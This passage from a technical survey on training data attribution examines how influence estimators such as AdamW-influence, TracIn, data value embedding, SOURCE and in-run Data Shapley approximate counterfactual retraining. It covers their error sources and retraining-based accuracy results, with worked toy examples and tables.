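There are three reasons to be cautious about the 35.7%. When Liu and colleagues continued training OLMo-1B, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, their perturbations changed only about 2.3% of its top predictions. They also did not measure loss barriers, so their results show that runs separate but not that they enter different valleys. Finally, much of the difference between checkpoints seems to come from the learning rate. Across ten checkpoints, the learning rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the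 final difference between the runs' updates, compared with 0.64 for their proposed sensitivity score.

Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuning was generally more stable than training from scratch, but more pre-training did not always make it more stable. On two language tasks, BERT models pre-trained for 2 million steps had larger barriers after fine-tuning than those pre-trained for 20,000 or 200,000 steps.

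### Making the outcome smoother

If a small change in the data greatly changes the final model, it may be better to make training more stable than to improve the estimator. Kwok and colleagues found that training was more stable with a longer warm-up (the initial period in which the learning rate rises), larger batches, or a wider, shallower network. Combining the wider network with the longer warm-up improved stability further, but did not eliminate barriers after perturbations at the start of training.

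In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) wanted to use gradient descent to improve choices made before training, such as the weight of each example. This requires the *metagradient*, which is the derivative of the trained model's performance with respect to such a choice. They found that the metagradients of standard training procedures were often infinite or otherwise unhelpful. They call a procedure *metasmooth* if its metagradient changes only gradually as the choice changes.

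Their practical test needs three training runs. The first uses the original data, the second adds a small change in a random direction, and the third doubles that change. For each parameter, they check whether the step from the first run to the second has the same sign as the step from the second to the third. They then average the agreements, giving more weight to parameters that moved further, to get a score between −1 and 1.

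They tried the test on ResNet-9, another small image classifier, by altering the pixels of 1,000 training images. Standard set-ups scored poorly. The score improved with a wider network, a scaled-down final output, and batch normalisation (a layer that standardises signals within each batch) placed before the nonlinear units instead of after them. The smoothest set-ups were nearly as accurate as the best, and metagradients were much more useful for optimising them.

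The test compares only signs, so it can miss a jump between valleys. With starting points of 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15, the two-valley example ends at about 0.991, −0.991 and −0.999. The endpoint changes by −1.98 and then by −0.008, and because both changes are negative, the score is 1. A large network that changes valley would probably score worse, because its many parameters are unlikely to all keep moving in the same directions. Even so, a high score is evidence about only one direction of change.

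For data attribution, smoothness means that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), whose *MAGIC* computes the exact derivative for large models, argue that no simple predictor is likely to work without this property. They point out that many standard training procedures lack it.

The derivative can predict the results of retraining well when conditions are favourable. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) assumes smooth training and compares the exact derivative's predictions with models retrained on reduced data, holding all other randomness fixed. For ResNet-9 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the average rank correlation was 0.91 after removing a random 1% of the images and 0.78 after removing 5%. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned from a fixed checkpoint,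 it was above 0.99 in both cases. Removing 1% of CIFAR-10 means removing 500 images, so these results are evidence against the idea that every small change sends a run to an unrelated outcome. The two experiments differ in data, optimiser and architecture, so the language model's higher correlation cannot be attributed to pre-training alone.

A smoother procedure produces a different model than a standard procedure would, and its influence scores describe only that model. Ilyas and Engstrom also suggest a simpler workaround of training normally for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point. They found that this was enough to make the rest of training smooth. The estimate then leaves out the data used in those first steps, and Kwok and colleagues found that the final network is most sensitive to small changes in the earliest updates.

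## Optimizer state, missing checkpoints and other replaced quantities

An influence estimate can be wrong even when the two runs stay close together, because its formula may not match the way the model was actually trained. Deng and colleagues sort the errors of trajectory-based estimates into three classes:

- **Config-level errors** arise when the formula misdescribes the training set-up, such as the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule or the composition of the batches.
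- **Algorithm-level errors** come from approximations in the calculation, chiefly the first-order expansion.
- **System-level errors** are numerical noise from rounding and non-deterministic hardware.

The error from unobserved counterfactual parameters is an algorithm-level error, but some algorithm-level errors are unrelated to the counterfactual run. For example, the estimators that Deng and colleagues test approximate the Hessian by products of gradients, and for most of their models the estimators use only a random part or a compressed version of the parameter vector.

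A log of the batches and learning rates supplies most of the set-up. The optimizer is harder to handle because Hara and colleagues derived their formula for SGD, while most large models are trained with AdamW.

### Two more unrecorded quantities

AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter. One averages the gradient and the other averages its square:

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

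Here $g_t$ is the average gradient of the batch, and squares, roots and divisions apply to each entry separately. Both averages start at zero, so AdamW divides them by $1-\beta_1^{t+1}$ and $1-\beta_2^{t+1}$ to correct for the low start, which gives $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. The update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta_tw)\,\theta_t-\eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\kappa}$$

where $w$ is the weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero, and $\kappa$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

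Removing an example changes $m_t$ and $v_t$ as well as the parameters. A log can hold both averages for the recorded run, but the counterfactual run has different averages, which nobody has computed.

The first epoch of the earlier toy case, again with the 4 removed, shows how much this can matter. The learning rate is still 0.5, but the optimizer is now AdamW with $\beta_1=0.9$, $\beta_2=0.95$ and no weight decay.

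| After the update on | Run | Parameter | $\hat m$ | $\hat v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {4, 2} | recorded | 0.500 | −3.000 | 9.000 |
| {4, 2} | 4 removed | 0.500 | −1.000 | 1.000 |
| {1, 3} | recorded | 0.970 | −2.211 | 5.538 |
| {1, 3} | 4 removed | 0.993 | −1.263 | 1.641 |

The first update divides the gradient by its own size, so both runs move by exactly 0.5. They then have the same parameter but different averages, which makes them separate at the second update. Removing the largest number in the data raises the parameter by 0.023. The SGD formula predicts a change of −0.5, which has the wrong sign and is about 21 times too large.

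The case is extreme, because the batch has only two examples and the averages have just started. With $\beta_2=0.999$, a common setting, $v_t$ eventually averages over roughly a thousand updates, and one example changes it very little. But the SGD formula would still be wrong, because it gives every parameter the same learning rate, while AdamW divides by a different $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ for each one. The formula also applies an example's gradient all at once, while AdamW spreads it over many updates through $m_t$.

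### Carrying the derivative through the averages

Under SGD, removing an example from a batch is equivalent to shifting the parameters just after the update. This doesn't hold under AdamW, because removing the example also changes the optimizer's running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient. Deng and colleagues therefore lower the example's weight in the batch gradient and derive the effect on the parameters and both averages. They call the result *AdamW-influence*.

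Let a dot denote the derivative with respect to the reduction in weight, evaluated on the recorded run. If the example appears at step $\tau$, the batch gradient changes at the rate $-g_*/M$, and the averages change at the rates

$$\dot m_\tau=-(1-\beta_1)\frac{g_*}{M},\qquad \dot v_\tau=-2(1-\beta_2)\,\frac{g_\tau\,g_*}{M}$$

At later steps the example no longer acts directly. The batch gradient changes only because the parameters have moved, at the rate $\dot g_t=H_t\dot\theta_t$, so

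$$\dot m_t=(1-\beta_1)\,\dot g_t+\beta_1\dot m_{t-1},\qquad \dot v_t=2(1-\beta_2)\,g_t\,\dot g_t+\beta_2\dot v_{t-1}$$

At step $\tau$ and every step after it, differentiating the AdamW update gives the change in the parameters:

$$\dot\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta_tw)\,\dot\theta_t-\eta_t\left[\frac{\dot{\hat m}_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\kappa}-\frac{\hat m_t\,\dot{\hat v}_t}{2\sqrt{\hat v_t}\,(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\kappa)^2}\right]$$

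(One displayed formula in the paper, for the first change in the parameters, omits the factors $1-\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_2$. The pseudo-code includes them.)

Stacking $\dot\theta_t$, $\dot m_{t-1}$ and $\dot v_{t-1}$ gives a vector three times as long as the parameter vector. Each update multiplies this vector by a matrix that depends only on the recorded run, so one backward pass is still enough for all the training examples. That pass takes about three times the computation and working memory of the SGD version.

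The derivative introduces a new error. In the toy case, AdamW-influence predicts a rise of 0.047, which has the right sign but is twice the true 0.023. The example occurs only once and the loss is quadratic, so the gradient and curvature substitutions add no error, and all of it comes from the averages. Removing the 4 lowers $\hat v$ from 9 to 1 at the first update, but the derivative predicts a fall of 12, to −3, which is impossible for an average of squares. The missing term is $(g_*/M)^2$, which shrinks quickly as the batch grows. The estimated effect on the first update is therefore only approximate under AdamW, although it is exact under SGD.

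### How well the matched formula does

Deng and colleagues trained four models with AdamW, removed each sampled example from a single training step, and retrained. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects on the test loss, where 1 means the estimate ranks the examples in the correct order.

| Model | Learning rate | AdamW formula | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
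| Small fully connected network, MNIST | $10^{-5}$ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Same | $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | $10^{-5}$ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| Same | $10^{-3}$ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Same | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |
| Same | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |

The AdamW formula does better in every row and roughly doubles the correlation for the two language models. The largest relative gain, a sixfold increase for the convolutional network at $10^{-3}$, only raises the correlation to 0.09, which is close to useless. Assuming the wrong optimizer was evidently not the main problem there.

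Deng and colleagues also ran the reverse comparison, which confirms that the match between the formula and the training optimizer matters. When they trained the fully connected network with SGD at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the SGD formula had a correlation of 0.707 and the AdamW formula only 0.047.

The SGD runs also provide some evidence about the other approximations. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, 78 updates barely change the parameters, so curvature should have little effect and the first-order estimate should be nearly exact. The correlation was 0.969 for the fully connected network but only 0.616 for the convolutional one. Deng and colleagues used a random subset of the convolutional network's parameters, which probably explains much of the gap, although rounding may also contribute because the effects are so small.

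Some mismatch may remain in the Llama results because those runs clipped the gradient to a maximum length of 1. Removing an example can change how much clipping shrinks the other examples' contributions to the gradient, and the derivation of AdamW-influence has no term for this.

For the fully connected network, Deng and colleagues also split the error of the SGD formula into three parts: the part removed by switching to the AdamW formula, the remaining error in the estimated parameters, and a small remainder that includes the endpoint substitution and numerical noise. After the switch, almost all the error came from the estimated parameters. This result does not isolate the error from the missing run, because the approximate Hessian also adds error to the estimated parameters.

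### TracIn drops the propagation

The first-order estimate needs the parameters and a Hessian-vector product at every step, but few training runs save the parameters that often. Saving more checkpoints would solve this problem, but it would not supply the missing counterfactual parameters. Many popular estimators are affected by both problems.

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the simplest of these. In its ideal form it takes every update that used the training example and adds up

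$$\frac{\eta_t}{M}\,\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta_t)^\top\nabla\ell(z^*;\theta_t)$$

Each term estimates how much the example's share of the update lowered the test loss at that step. The practical version evaluates the same kind of product at a few checkpoints, whether or not the example was in the batch at those steps.

TracIn's formula has no propagation matrices. It also takes the test gradient at step $t$, while the first-order estimate takes it at the end of training. In the earlier two-epoch SGD case, with test example 2, the ideal version gives the training example 4 a score of 2.14, but removing that example raises the final test loss by only 0.022. TracIn counts the full effect of the 4 at the start of training, when it moved the parameter from 0 towards 2, even though later updates would have made up for most of its absence.

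The fast version of a method called HYDRA drops the propagation differently. It uses the test gradient at the end of training and sets every Hessian to zero, so each change passes through later updates unaltered. In the same toy case, it predicts a change of −0.293, while the first-order estimate is −0.076.

Restoring the propagation and taking the test gradient at the end of training would turn either method into the first-order estimate. The gradient, curvature and endpoint substitutions would remain.

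### Data value embedding replaces the Hessian

Wang and colleagues do keep the propagation in their data value embedding, but they build the Hessian from gradients that training has already computed:

$$H_t\approx\frac1M\sum_{z\in B_t}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)^\top$$

This makes the calculation much cheaper. Write $e_t(z)$ for the embedding, or estimated displacement, of an example $z$ used at step $t$. Substituting the approximate Hessian into the one-epoch formula gives

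$$e_\tau(z^*)=\frac{\eta_\tau}{M}\Big[g_*-\sum_{t>\tau}\sum_{z\in B_t}\big(\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)^\top g_*\big)\,e_t(z)\Big]$$

The embeddings of later examples determine those of earlier ones, so the algorithm works backwards from the last step. If a later example has a similar gradient, the inner product is large and positive, so the later example's embedding reduces the earlier one's. For example, a text about quantum computing has less influence on the final model if many similar texts come after it.

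For large models, Wang and colleagues add two more shortcuts. They compress the gradients by random projection, and they treat each layer separately, which ignores effects between layers. On the language model Pythia-410M, their method processed 668 examples per second, compared with 42 for an efficient implementation of the influence function.

Gradient products are a rough substitute for curvature. In the toy case the true Hessian is always 1, but at the third update the examples 4 and 2 have gradients −2.25 and −0.25, whose squares average 2.56. Using this approximation at every step gives an estimated displacement of −0.196. The exact Hessian gives −0.406, and the true displacement is −0.469. The approximation has better support for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, and Wang and colleagues justify it for that loss. Even for that loss, a matrix of gradient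 products can't represent negative curvature. In the two-valley case from the previous section, it would miss the stretch near the ridge where small displacements grow.

A data value embedding computed with the exact Hessian and the full parameter vector would equal the first-order estimate for one occurrence. That estimate would still involve the curvature and endpoint substitutions, and summing the embeddings from several epochs would also introduce the gradient substitution.

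A model trained with Adam would still have the config-level error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge using SGD as a proxy for Adam and say that it was effective in their experiments. Their study of Pythia-410M found high influence at the start of training, then a long period of low influence, then a gradual rise. Selecting training data only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked nearly as well as selecting it throughout, so the pattern has some practical value. But the SGD column in the table above comes from the same efficient method, and for GPT-2 at $10^{-5}$ it reaches only 0.480, compared with 0.842 for the matched formula. The proxy may be good enough for broad patterns and still rank individual examples poorly.

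### SOURCE averages over stretches of training

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* handles the missing checkpoints with a method called SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients, the Hessian and the learning rate as constant on average within each. The experiments mostly used six checkpoints and three segments.

With a constant Hessian, the long product of propagation matrices simplifies. For a segment of $K$ updates with average learning rate $\bar\eta$, Hessian $\bar H$ and removed-example gradient $\bar g_*$, the estimated displacement at the end of the segment is

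$$\frac1n\big(I-e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H}\big)\bar H^{-1}\bar g_*$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. Each later segment multiplies this by its own $e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H}$, and SOURCE adds up the contributions of all the segments.

The formula resembles the classical influence function but allows for unfinished training. With $\bar\eta=0.1$ and $K=100$, the factor in front of $\bar g_*/n$ is almost exactly 1 in a direction with curvature 1, as in the classical formula. In a direction with curvature 0.01, it is 9.5 instead of the classical 100, because 100 updates are far too few to reach the minimum in such a flat direction.

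SOURCE uses a Gauss–Newton approximation to the Hessian, which again excludes downward curvature. For SGD with momentum, it divides the learning rate by $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the momentum coefficient. For Adam, it multiplies the gradients by the recorded scaling and ignores how the removal would change that scaling. In the toy AdamW case, differentiating through $m_t$ but holding $v_t$ at its recorded values would give −0.50, no better than the SGD formula. In a long run with large batches, the scaling depends much less on any one example, so holding it fixed is more reasonable.

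A comparison on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, helps separate the error due to missing checkpoints from the error due to missing curvature. The test retrained networks on random halves of the data and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs.

| Method | Parameters used | Hessian | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA (fast version) | every step | zero | 0.16 |
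| TracIn | 6 checkpoints | none | 0.20 |
| Influence function | final model | approximate | 0.30 |
| SOURCE | 6 checkpoints | approximate | 0.46 |

SOURCE performed best even though it used only six checkpoints, while HYDRA performed worst with the complete record. On this task, at least, leaving out the curvature reduced accuracy far more than leaving out most of the recorded parameters. The test removes half the data at once and averages over several retrainings, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the estimates are for a single example in a particular run. SOURCE's assumption that gradients and Hessians stay constant within each segment may also fail in the pre-training of large language models, where both can change drastically. Using more segments would help but require more computation.

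If SOURCE used one segment per update, and the actual batch gradients and Hessians instead of averages, it would become the first-order estimate. It would still use the derivative at the example's full weight to predict the effect of reducing that weight to zero.

### In-run Data Shapley scores one step at a time

The *Shapley value*, from game theory, divides a group's total gain among its members. Each member's share is the average of what it adds when it joins, over all possible orders of joining. Computing these shares for training data normally requires a huge number of retrainings. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) avoids retraining by dividing the change in test loss from each update separately, always starting from the recorded parameters, and then adding the shares over the run.

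A batch has too many subsets to try them all, even for one update, so the method approximates the change in test loss. A first-order approximation gives exactly the ideal TracIn score. A second-order approximation adds a term for the overlap between an example's effect and that of the rest of its batch, so near-identical examples share the credit. The errors per update are of order $\eta^2$ and $\eta^3$ respectively.

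The method is fast because a linear layer's gradient is the product of two short vectors: the layer's input $a$ and the error signal $\delta$ that comes back from the loss. The inner product of the gradients for a training and a test example is then

$$(\delta_{\text{train}}^\top\delta_{\text{test}})\,(a_{\text{train}}^\top a_{\text{test}})$$

which needs neither gradient in full. The first-order version can therefore run alongside training with almost no extra time.

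In the two-epoch toy case, the second-order version attributes a 1.21 reduction in test loss to the example 4, compared with 2.14 for the first-order version. Because the loss is quadratic, 1.21 is the exact Shapley value for these updates, but it is still far larger than the 0.022 by which removing the example raises the final loss. The method divides the recorded run's total fall in test loss among the training examples. It does not account for how later updates would have differed without the example.

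Computing each update exactly instead of approximating it would therefore leave no error from counterfactual parameters, because this definition of credit never uses them. This is an advantage for dividing credit for a run that took place. As an estimate of the effect of removing data, however, the score would still lack propagation. Adding propagation would bring back the substitutions in the first-order estimate.

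*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to Adam. It keeps the averages from earlier steps fixed at their recorded values and calculates each example's effect on one Adam update. The resulting scores correlated above 0.99 with the actual one-step changes in test loss, compared with 0.84 for the SGD version (the paper's introduction gives 0.74). On a small GPT-2 model, training ran at 95% of normal speed with the paper's faster approximation.

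This near-perfect result covers only the step in which the example appears. With $\beta_1=0.9$, once the averages have settled, a tenth of a gradient's total weight in $m_t$ acts in that step and the rest acts in later updates, which the one-step test leaves out.

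## How large the error is when the missing run is actually trained

Researchers can measure the error by training the counterfactual run for each example in a sample and comparing the true effects with the estimates. For small logistic regressions, the first-order estimate ranks the examples almost perfectly. For neural networks, its accuracy ranges from excellent to worthless and depends heavily on the learning rate and the length of the run.

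### How to score an estimate

Most of these comparisons measure how well the estimate ranks the examples. The rank correlations in the previous section are Spearman correlations, which are ordinary correlations computed on the ranks of the values. *Kendall's tau* is the share of all pairs of examples that the estimate puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order, so a tau of 0.45 means that 72.5% of the pairs are in the right order.

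The *Jaccard index* compares two sets, such as the most influential examples according to the estimate and according to retraining. It is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. Two lists of 20 that share 10 examples score 10/30, or 0.33. Sets chosen at random score about 0.05 if each contains 10% of the examples, but 0.54 if each contains 70%, because larger sets overlap more by chance.

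An estimator that returned half the true effect of every example would score perfectly on all three measures. Detecting that error requires a measure of how large the errors are, such as the *root-mean-square error* (RMSE), which gives the most weight to the largest errors.

### The first comparison

Hara and colleagues ran their retraining test on census records (Adult), forum posts about PC and Mac hardware (20Newsgroups), and MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7. The test used 100 random draws of 200 examples each. The Jaccard index compares the 20 examples with the most extreme effects, ten in each direction.

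| Model and data | Tau, first-order estimate | Tau, classical influence function | Jaccard, first-order estimate | Jaccard, classical influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Adult | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression, 20Newsgroups | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Network, Adult | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
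| Network, 20Newsgroups | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Network, MNIST | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The first-order estimate beat the classical influence function in every row, but it was still far from reliable for the networks. A Jaccard index of 0.37 means it found about 11 of the 20 most influential MNIST images.

The drop from logistic regression to networks is partly due to the learning rates, which added up to 10 over each network run but only to between 0.4 and 5.5 over the logistic regression runs. The networks could therefore move further from the recorded run. The test was also slightly lenient, because it leaves out the endpoint substitution.

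### Correcting for repeated removals

Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same three datasets with 400 training examples and 20 random seeds. Their test does include the endpoint substitution. These are their results for a two-layer network on clean data:

| Data | RMSE, first-order | RMSE, accumulative | Tau, first-order | Tau, accumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.0024 | 0.0022 | 0.406 | 0.422 |
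| 20Newsgroups | 0.0182 | 0.0178 | 0.225 | 0.263 |
| MNIST | 0.0034 | 0.0020 | 0.401 | 0.406 |

The average reduction in RMSE is 17%, but it comes mostly from MNIST, where the error fell by 41%. The MNIST figure is uncertain because a few bad runs probably account for much of it. The standard deviation of the first-order RMSE across seeds was 0.0061, almost twice the mean.

The MNIST ranking barely improved even though the RMSE fell so much. The scatter plots suggest that this is because the first-order estimate has its largest errors on the examples with the largest effects, and the correction reduces those errors. Those examples dominate the RMSE, while tau gives every pair of examples the same weight.

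Shi and colleagues also added noise to the data. With noisy features, they report an average improvement in tau of 38%, but more than half of that comes from a single case in which tau rose from 0.05 to 0.11. With noisy labels, the correction barely changed the size of the error. When 30% of the MNIST labels were wrong, it lowered the RMSE from 0.0495 to 0.0488 and raised tau from 0.14 to 0.15. Most of the error there probably came from something other than the gradient substitution, such as changes in curvature, although errors that partly cancel can also make a correction look ineffective.

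For logistic regression on clean data, the pattern was reversed. On 20Newsgroups the correction raised tau from 0.91 to 0.97 and the Jaccard index for the top 10% from 0.69 to 0.94, but lowered the RMSE only from 0.0104 to 0.0099. The endpoint substitution could explain this, since both estimates use the same slope and therefore miss the same curvature in the validation loss.

The ranking could also be poor with a convex loss. For logistic regression on 20Newsgroups with a little feature noise, tau was 0.18, and the correction raised it to 0.19.

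### Training for longer

The correction should matter more in long runs, where each example recurs many times. Shi and colleagues tested this on 20Newsgroups over 40 epochs, with ten seeds and several batch sizes and learning rates.

In the network runs, the RMSE of both estimates rose with training, but more slowly for the accumulative estimate. In the most favourable setting, the first-order estimate's Jaccard index for the top 10% fell from 0.82 at epoch 2 to below 0.70 at epoch 38, while the accumulative estimate's stayed above 0.8. For logistic regression, the correction reduced the RMSE by 1% at epoch 2 and by as much as 86% at epoch 38.

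For the networks, the correction also reduced the error more when batches were larger. At a learning rate of 0.01, it reduced the RMSE at epoch 38 by 32% with batches of 20, by 36% with batches of 200, and by 46% with batches of 400. This fits the error recursion, because smaller batches mean more updates per epoch, and so more curvature error that the correction does not remove.

In a separate MNIST experiment, they compared two cheaper estimators, TracIn and data value embedding, and applied the accumulative correction to the second. These are the values of tau:

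| Method | 4 epochs | 16 epochs | 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.82 | 0.67 | −0.15 |
| Data value embedding | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Data value embedding with the correction | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

TracIn did better than the uncorrected embedding after 4 epochs, but after 32 epochs it ordered fewer than half of the pairs correctly. Shi and colleagues attribute this to TracIn's lack of a propagation matrix. The correction improved the embedding at every training length, but the improvement did not grow steadily with the number of epochs.

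These numbers may come from just one run, which would make them less reliable, although Shi and colleagues describe them as averages over five. In the same table, 35 of the 36 Jaccard values are fractions that a single run with 400 examples could produce exactly, which would be unlikely if they were averages of five runs.

They also applied the correction for repeated removals to an Adam-based score that compares gradient directions. After four epochs on MNIST, the Jaccard index for the top 10% was 0.039 both with and without the correction, slightly worse than choosing at random. The score was already inaccurate for other reasons, which the correction doesn't address.

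### Does a better estimate clean data better?

Shi and colleagues also deleted the images that were most harmful according to each estimate and retrained the model. They report that their accumulative estimate improves on the first-order estimate by 20% on MNIST and 30% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, though, the lowest error rate was 15.5% with the accumulative estimate and about 15.8% with the first-order one, a relative reduction of only 2%, or about 30 of the 10,000 test images. The 30% could only refer to how much more the accumulative estimate improved on the original model, and would fit if that model had an error rate of about 16.8%.

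On MNIST, removing ten training images lowered the error rate, averaged over five seeds, from about 0.875% to 0.72%, which is roughly 15 fewer misclassified test images.

The original cleansing experiment had a different limitation. For their main results, Hara and colleagues left out the flagged images only in the last of 20 epochs. This may partly explain why a version of the estimator that retraced only the last epoch did as well as the full version. An appendix also covers leaving the images out of all 20 epochs.

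### Splitting the error into parts

The previous section mentioned how Deng and colleagues split the SGD formula's error into three parts for a small MNIST network trained with AdamW. Let $e_{\text{SGD}}$ and $e_{\text{AdamW}}$ be the errors in the predicted change in test loss when the estimator assumes SGD and AdamW respectively, and let $\hat\Delta_T$ be the displacement that the AdamW formula predicts. The split is then

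$$|e_{\text{SGD}}| = \big(|e_{\text{SGD}}|-|e_{\text{AdamW}}|\big) + \big|\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta_T)^\top(\Delta_T-\hat\Delta_T)\big| + \text{rest}$$

The first part comes from assuming the wrong optimizer, and the second from the remaining error in the estimated parameters.

For test example 2 in the previous section's AdamW toy case, the SGD formula's error in the loss is 0.539. Of this, 0.515 comes from assuming the wrong optimizer, 0.024 from the remaining error in the estimated parameter, and 0.0003 from the endpoint substitution.

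In the MNIST network, once the formula matched the optimizer, most of the remaining error came from the estimated parameters. Matching the optimizer removed a larger share of the total error when the learning rate was low or few updates remained. At high learning rates and early in training, the error from the estimated parameters was so large that the choice of formula mattered less.

This decomposition does not measure the gradient substitution, because each image drops out of only one update. The second part also combines errors from the curvature substitution, the linear treatment of AdamW's running averages, and the use of gradient products in place of the true Hessian. In the experiments of Shi and colleagues, comparing the two estimates shows the effect of correcting the gradient substitution but does not separate the curvature error from the endpoint error. Neither group measured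 the gradient and curvature errors separately on the same model.

### Learning rate and remaining steps

Deng and colleagues then varied the learning rate. The table shows the rank correlation between estimated and true effects for the two MNIST networks after one epoch of 78 updates. Each estimate uses the formula that matches the optimizer.

| Learning rate | Fully connected, AdamW | Convolutional, AdamW | Fully connected, SGD | Convolutional, SGD |
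|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.349 | 0.389 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.090 | 0.707 | 0.808 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.294 | 0.511 | 0.939 | 0.599 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.786 | 0.791 | 0.968 | 0.613 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.948 | 0.767 | 0.969 | 0.616 |

Lower learning rates generally gave better rankings. The clearest exception is the convolutional network trained with SGD, where the correlation peaked at $10^{-3}$ and fell at lower rates. The estimator uses only some of that network's parameters, but this does not explain the peak.

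The best results come from runs that hardly train the model. AdamW typically moves each parameter by no more than about the learning rate per update, so 78 updates at $10^{-5}$ move it by less than 0.001. The AdamW estimates were poor at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, which is much more common for small networks.

The error also shrinks as fewer updates follow the removal. When very few updates remained, the AdamW formula ranked the images within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested, from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$.

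The GPT-2 results show the effect of the run's total length. Each model trained for three epochs on 256-token blocks of text, so doubling the number of blocks from 512 to 1,024 doubled the number of updates.

| Learning rate | Correlation, 48 updates | Correlation, 96 updates |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.672 | 0.327 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.787 | 0.471 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.810 | 0.785 |

Doubling the run's length halved the correlation at the highest learning rate but made almost no difference at the lowest. This would be expected if each update adds an error that grows with the learning rate, but the longer runs also used more data, which may have contributed to the difference. Even the longer run is tiny compared with typical language-model training runs.

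The same trade-off appears when the estimates guide data selection. Deng and colleagues trained the fully connected network on the half of each candidate batch that seemed most likely to reduce the validation loss 2, 5, 10 or 25 updates later. The best choice was 5 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 at $10^{-3}$ and 25 at $10^{-4}$. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect but makes the estimate less accurate, and the accuracy falls sooner at a high learning rate.

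In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) continued training a finished model with and without an example and compared the resulting difference with several estimates. They averaged over random seeds and adjusted for the change that further training causes on its own. Methods that use only gradients could be accurate at first but got worse as training continued. Influence functions, which also use the Hessian, stayed accurate for longer but never matched the early accuracy of the gradient-only methods. All of these methods use only the finished model's parameters, so the result shows how far ahead one can predict from a single checkpoint, not how accurate an estimate that follows the whole run would be.

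### Larger models

For Llama 3.2-1B, the largest model that Deng and colleagues tested, the correlation was as low as 0.276. The learning rate was supposed to warm up over 100 updates, but the run had only 64, so the rate never reached its nominal value. They also averaged estimates from ten small random selections of the parameters to make the calculation feasible. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that the missing counterfactual parameters are the main source of error.

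Ilyas and Engstrom avoided most of these approximations. They computed the exact derivative through a smoothed training run, removed random groups containing 1% of the data, and retrained with all other randomness fixed. The rank correlation between predicted and true losses was 0.96 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions. The best existing methods reached about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. Ilyas and Engstrom's predicted losses were also about the right size, whereas the baselines' predictions had to be rescaled before they could be plotted against the true losses.

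These are the strongest results for a first-order estimate at this scale. The exact derivative also uses only the recorded run, so its success suggests that much of the error in methods that need less compute comes from their other approximations.

The test used groups of examples, so it is weaker evidence about individual ones. Chen and colleagues show that if the effects of the examples are additive, the ordinary correlation over random groups of a fixed size equals the correlation between the estimated and true effects of single examples. This no longer holds when removals interact. The correlation stays the same if the estimator doubles every score or adds the same amount to each, so it is not enough to confirm that the values are right.

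Testing single removals in larger models takes many runs because one example usually has a small effect. *LoRIF* (2026) describes an experiment that trained the smallest GPT-2 model 2,550 times. For each of 50 random seeds, one run used all 1,024 training sequences and 50 others each left out a different sequence. Runs with the same seed shared their initial parameters and batch order. LoGRA, a scalable influence function that does not follow the training run, had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with the true effects after averaging over seeds.

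*Unrolled differentiation*, which follows the run, can do much better on average effects. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, the correlation between its estimates and the results of single-example retraining was close to zero at first, because differences between seeds hid the effect of removing one example. It approached 0.9 after both the predictions and the retrained models were averaged over hundreds of seeds. The full and retrained runs used independent seeds, so this result doesn't show that the method can predict what removing an example would have done to one particular model.

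## Methods that come closer to the missing run

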